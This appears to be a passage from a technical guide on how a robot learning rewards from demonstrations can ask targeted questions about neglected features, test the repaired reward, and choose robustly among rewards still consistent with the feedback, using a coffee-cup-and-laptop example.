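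## Choosing a question and checking that the gap has closed

The best question depends on why the robot is uncertain and on what the person can show or say. Each study so far has tested only one or two kinds of question, so this guide combines their results.

| Situation | What to ask | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis is sure and the person can demonstrate the feature | Name the feature and request a few demonstrations | The learned reward improved when the robot named the feature and weighted the new demonstrations to match |
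| The diagnosis is sure but the feature is hard to demonstrate | Name the feature and request comparisons | Comparisons took far less physical effort |
| The diagnosis is doubtful | Request comparisons without naming a feature | The answers can correct any feature, including one the diagnosis missed |
| The feature may be irrelevant | Ask whether it matters | An indifferent person has no particular path to demonstrate |
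| The balance between features is unknown | Request comparisons that trade one feature against another | Answers about one feature alone say nothing about balance |
| The feature may be missing from the robot's list | Ask for the reason behind a choice, then for feature traces | No weights on the existing features can express the preference |

Several rows may apply in turn. If someone finds the arm hard to steer and may not care about the laptop, the robot can first ask whether the laptop matters, then request comparisons that involve it, and finally request comparisons that weigh it against the cup.

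Whether to explain a doubtful diagnosis is a trade-off, because explanations helped real people considerably in Merker and colleagues' comparison study. A compromise would be to name two or three suspect features, which gives the person some guidance and still lets them weigh those features against each other.

Asking people to rate each feature's importance can make the balance between features look too even. In *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, doctors rated seven considerations, and each received between 12.6% and 15.8% of the total importance. In choices between hypothetical cases, the safety of the fetus accounted for 71% and the drug's efficacy for under 6%. The 71% depends partly on how bad the worst hypothetical outcome was, but the ratings barely showed that one consideration dominated. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language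 Models* (2024) also concludes that people find it much harder to specify weights than to rank features.

*Coactive Critiquing* (2016) detects a possible missing feature by checking whether any set of weights would rank all the person's choices correctly. If none would, the program asks why the person preferred one option and adds the reason as a new feature. Noisy answers can also fail this check when no feature is missing. Someone with a weight of 2 on clearance who answers ten questions, each comparing options that differ by one unit of clearance, will contradict themselves 72% of the time. Repeating a question before adding a feature would avoid many of these false alarms.

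Sometimes the person has no preference to report yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) borrows a distinction from economics between features that people can judge when asked, features they must experience first, and features they need expert knowledge to judge. The laptop's owner probably knows that coffee should stay away from the laptop, but they may have to watch the arm move before they can say how fast a full cup should pass their face.

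### Testing the repaired reward

Merker and colleagues measure success by normalised reward, which shows whether the learned reward's top-ranked trajectories are good on average. This average can stay high even when the weight on a feature that seldom matters is wrong. Suppose an upright cup and a path clear of the laptop are each worth 2, so a run scores between 0 and 4, and the laptop is near the route in only 5 of 100 scenes. A robot that ignores the laptop scores 4 in the other 95 scenes and 2 in those five. Its average is 3.9, or 0.975 after rescaling, although it fails every time the laptop is in the way.

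The way Merker and colleagues select trajectories could hide further failures. They rank 10,000 test trajectories from many different starts and goals together and keep the top 20. Those 20 may come from starts and goals that made the laptop easy to avoid, but a robot in use has to pick up the cup wherever someone left it.

Normalised reward can also exaggerate a fault. In the knife experiment, the methods' scores differed more than some of their visible paths did, because the stove feature measured distance from the cooktop's centre. Outside an experiment, nobody knows the true reward, so the person's own choices have to serve as the standard.

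A direct test would be to show the person pairs of trajectories that differ only in clearance, with the same start, goal, tilt, height and distance from the person. The robot should not name the laptop or learn from the answers. Suppose there are ten such pairs, each differing by one unit of clearance, and the learned reward favours the path with more clearance in every pair. The reward passes if the person agrees with it at least eight times. Someone with a weight of 2 on clearance would agree that often about 89% of the time, and someone indifferent to clearance about 5% of the time. Exact matches may be rare with a seven-jointed arm, but a simulator can search for pairs that differ very little in the other features.

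Neither this test nor the same test applied to the cup can show whether the balance between clearance and uprightness is right. If the weight on uprightness falls from 0.71 to 0.44 while the weight on clearance rises to 0.9, the robot still prefers an upright cup when all else is equal. The error appears only when the features conflict. The tester could offer one path with little clearance and an upright cup, and another with more clearance and a slightly tilted cup, then increase the tilt until the person switches to the first path. With those weights, the robot would accept about twice as much tilt for the same clearance as a person who weighs the two equally.

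A check on the features that the demonstrations taught well should start before the first question. The tester sets aside some pairs that test tilt, height and distance from the person, including some that trade these features against each other, and records the person's choices. If the learned reward predicted those choices before the questions but doesn't afterwards, the repair has made the reward less accurate on those features.

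Finally, the tester should move the laptop and then remove it. The robot's path should bend around the new position, then straighten when the laptop is gone. If the path still curves around the empty space, the robot has probably learned to prefer a particular path shape. Test scenes from the same table as the training data might never reveal this, just as Tien and colleagues' held-out comparisons did not reveal the error in their feeding robot.

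### How a question can mislead

The table assumes that the true weights are positive, so "too high" means that the robot cares too much about the feature.

| What goes wrong | Weight on the feature in question | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| The person takes the question as a hint that the feature matters | Too high | Too low by comparison |
| The person concentrates harder than the robot assumes | Too high | No direct effect |
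| The person hardly attends, despite the question | Too close to zero | No direct effect |
| The person still weighs features that the robot assumes they are ignoring | Too high if the options that do well on this feature also do well on the others, too low if they do badly | No direct effect |
| The person demonstrates a safe working distance instead of the greatest distance | Too low | No direct effect |
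| The robot flags a well-taught feature by mistake | Too close to zero until enough answers arrive | Too high by comparison |
| The robot pools focused demonstrations with ordinary ones | Too low, but rising | Falling towards zero |
| The robot limits the total size of the weights and asks about only one feature | Too high | Too low |
| The robot treats features the person doesn't mention as unimportant | No direct effect | Too close to zero for those features |

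The order of the options can also affect which one people choose. In *Human–AI collaboration*, people who chose between two AI agents after a questionnaire favoured the first agent they had seen, while those who chose before the questionnaire favoured the second. If the robot always shows the wide path first, an order effect like this could look like a preference about the laptop. Randomising the order turns this bias into noise, which pulls the estimated weight towards zero.

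The wording of a comparison can also change the answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the reward in a grid-world delivery game, then asked them to compare paths. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards the rewards collected along the path. In a version with chance events, a wording meant to focus people on expected outcomes significantly shifted answers towards the quality of the decisions. Only nine or ten people answered each wording, but they had all learned the same reward, so the results suggest that wording can change how people apply their preferences even when the preferences stay the same.

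### Does asking about a feature inflate its weight?

*Here's What I've Learned* showed in an online survey that people can infer what a robot is learning from its questions. A question about the laptop may therefore suggest that the laptop should matter. No published robot study appears to have measured whether this inflates the feature's weight. Merker and colleagues' studies couldn't test it because participants already knew that distance from the laptop was an objective.

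The closest evidence comes from choices about food. Hutcherson, Tusche and Kable (2022), in *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice*, fitted weights on taste and health to the choices of more than 110 people:

| Instruction | Weight on taste | Weight on health |
|---|---|---|
| Respond naturally | 0.0058 | 0.0005 |
| Focus on health | 0.0027 | 0.0042 |

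A learner that took these weights at face value would infer from the natural choices that taste matters almost twelve times as much as health, and from the focused choices that health matters about one and a half times as much as taste. It isn't clear which ratio is closer to what people want. Some may care about health but forget it when they see food, and others may just have followed the instruction. Merker and colleagues' request to "please focus on this feature" is very similar to that instruction, so it could plausibly have a large effect too.

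The food data also give reason to doubt the assumption that people ignore every feature the robot doesn't name. People who focused on health still gave taste 47% of its usual weight. In a separate experiment on dividing money, 49 people who focused on their partner's feelings gave their own payoff 51% of its usual weight.

Suppose the same happens with the coffee, and the person's true weight is 2 on both features. When the robot names the laptop, clearance keeps its weight of 2 but uprightness counts as only 1. If the clear path tips the cup, the log odds of choosing it are 2 − 1 = 1, and a robot that sets β to zero for the cup estimates a weight of 1 on clearance. If the clear path also keeps the cup upright, the log odds are 2 + 1 = 3, and the robot estimates 3. Setting β for the cup to half its usual value would give the correct estimate of 2 in both cases, although someone would have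 to measure the right fraction for robot tasks.

Weaker prompts also affect choices. In *Health Prompts Affect Consideration of Health but Not Intertemporal Preferences*, a study of 1,005 people, a short message just before a food choice made people consider health more and choose healthier food. It didn't change how they traded present against future benefits, which suggests it worked mainly through attention. *Focusing on Future Consequences Enhances Self-Controlled Dietary Choices* found that focusing explicitly on health had more effect than subtle cues. A robot that silently varies clearance might therefore influence people less than one that names the laptop, but it would also be less likely to remind someone who had forgotten the laptop.

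Asking people about their intentions may slightly change what they do later. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, with larger effects for socially desirable behaviour. In a 2016 commentary, Rodrigues and colleagues noted that another review had reached a different conclusion and considered the case for using such questions in public health limited. These studies measured later behaviour rather than the weight people put on a feature.

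Two studies, however, found that earlier questions had little effect. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, 459 people with diabetes assigned weights to seven features of glucose monitors. The average weights differed by less than 0.02 depending on whether people had first made choices between monitors. In *Human–AI collaboration*, answering a questionnaire first didn't noticeably change which factors drove people's choices. But neither study singled out one feature, as a targeted query does, so they are weak evidence that singling one out is harmless.

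*Does technique matter*, a pilot study, found that people who had already completed another weighting exercise gave more weight to low-ranked criteria and less to high-ranked ones. This happened when they allocated points, ranked the criteria or compared them in pairs, but the order of the exercises made no consistent difference when they picked the best and worst criteria from a set. If a neglected feature starts near the bottom of someone's ranking, repeated questioning could raise its weight in the same way.

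A robot could test for this effect by asking the same comparisons on another day without mentioning the laptop. If the preference for clear paths disappears, the person may have agreed only to be helpful, or may have forgotten the laptop again. To tell which, the robot could ask, "Going round the laptop takes three seconds longer. Is that worth it?" Someone who agreed only to be helpful may say no once they know the detour takes longer.

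### Choosing when several rewards remain

Even good questions may leave several rewards consistent with the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a way to act on what is known. They call the rewards that satisfy all the feedback the feasible set, written R here. The intended use of the reward has a loss L(r, x), which measures how much the choice x would cost if r were the true reward. Many existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the x with the smallest worst-case loss:

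x\* = argminₓ max over r in R of L(r, x)

The worst-case loss of x\* measures how far the feedback falls short of what the task requires. The paper calls this loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that use.

In their example, a learner must estimate how much more Alice would like a policy that always steers right along a road than one that always steers left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards still consistent with that feedback allow any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner that picked one of these rewards arbitrarily could be wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the learner still can't tell which policy Alice prefers.

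When the task is to plan a path, the loss is how far the path falls short of the best one under each candidate reward. Suppose the weight on clearance could be −2, 0 or 2, and keeping clear costs 0.2 in extra distance:

| Weight on clearance | Loss from the clear path | Loss from the close path |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.8 |

These losses are the same whether the designer scores clearance or closeness, which removes one problem with risk-averse planning. But if the robot must commit to one path, it still carries the coffee past the laptop, because the worst loss there is 1.8, compared with 2.2 for going round. If we rule out −2 because hardly anyone wants coffee near a laptop, the robot goes round instead, since the worst loss for going round falls to 0.2.

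The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the feasible set. If the robot treats careless demonstrations as near-optimal, it may exclude every reward that gives the laptop a substantial weight. The robust choice is then to pass close to the laptop, with a misleadingly small worst-case loss. The robot therefore has to discount what the demonstrations imply about the ignored feature before it can plan robustly.

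### Caution or another question

Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback when the worst-case loss is too large, or accepting a weaker guarantee if no more is available. Once the loss is acceptable, whether another question is worthwhile depends on how much the robot loses by acting cautiously and how often it will have to do so.

Take the person who has a 34% chance of caring about the laptop, with a weight of 2 if they do and 0 if they don't. A cautious robot always takes the detour, which is unnecessary 66% of the time. With a detour penalty of 0.2, its expected loss is about 0.13 per trip. The robot could instead ask whether the laptop matters, and take the detour only if the answer is yes. If 95% of people who care say yes, and so do 20% of those who don't, the expected loss falls to about 0.06. That reduction of 0.07 per trip may not justify interrupting someone for a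 single cup of coffee.

If the penalty for the detour is 0.8, taking it without asking has an expected loss of about 0.53 per trip, and asking reduces this to about 0.13. A robot that makes the trip every morning should ask, since one answer reduces the expected loss by about 0.4 each day. However, the 5% of people who care but say no would have coffee carried past their laptop every time. Where a spill would do serious damage, the robot should keep its distance from the laptop until it has stronger evidence than a single no.

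Lazzati and Metelli also provide an efficient algorithm for estimating how strongly someone prefers one given policy to another, but it doesn't search through all the paths an arm could take. Their proof-of-concept experiment uses simulated feedback, so it doesn't show how well robust choice works with answers from real people.

### Beyond the tabletop

Merker and colleagues have tested diagnosis and targeted questions together only in simulation, on arm tasks and a small grid. They list moving objects and larger sets of features as situations still to test.

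Having more features and a moving person could both make the diagnosis harder. In the earlier worked example, the variance test wrongly flagged an attended feature about 3% of the time, which matters little with four features. With fifty attended features, that rate would produce one or two false alarms per session, and each could erase a correct weight. If the person beside the table walks about, their distance from the cup may vary widely even when the demonstrator watches them carefully. To avoid mistaking this variation for inattention, the robot would need reference distributions from scenes with similar movement.

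Outside robotics, Chetty and colleagues' supermarket experiment and the food study both support the idea that directing people's attention changes their choices. But neither study began with demonstrations, identified a neglected feature or corrected a learned reward.

The basic ambiguity should arise whenever a learner infers what people want from behaviour that reflects uneven attention, because the model uses only the product of attention and weight. People's responses to a targeted question are more likely to depend on the setting. Someone guiding a coffee cup can stop and think about a laptop, but a driver in traffic may not have time to consider a feature the car has just named.
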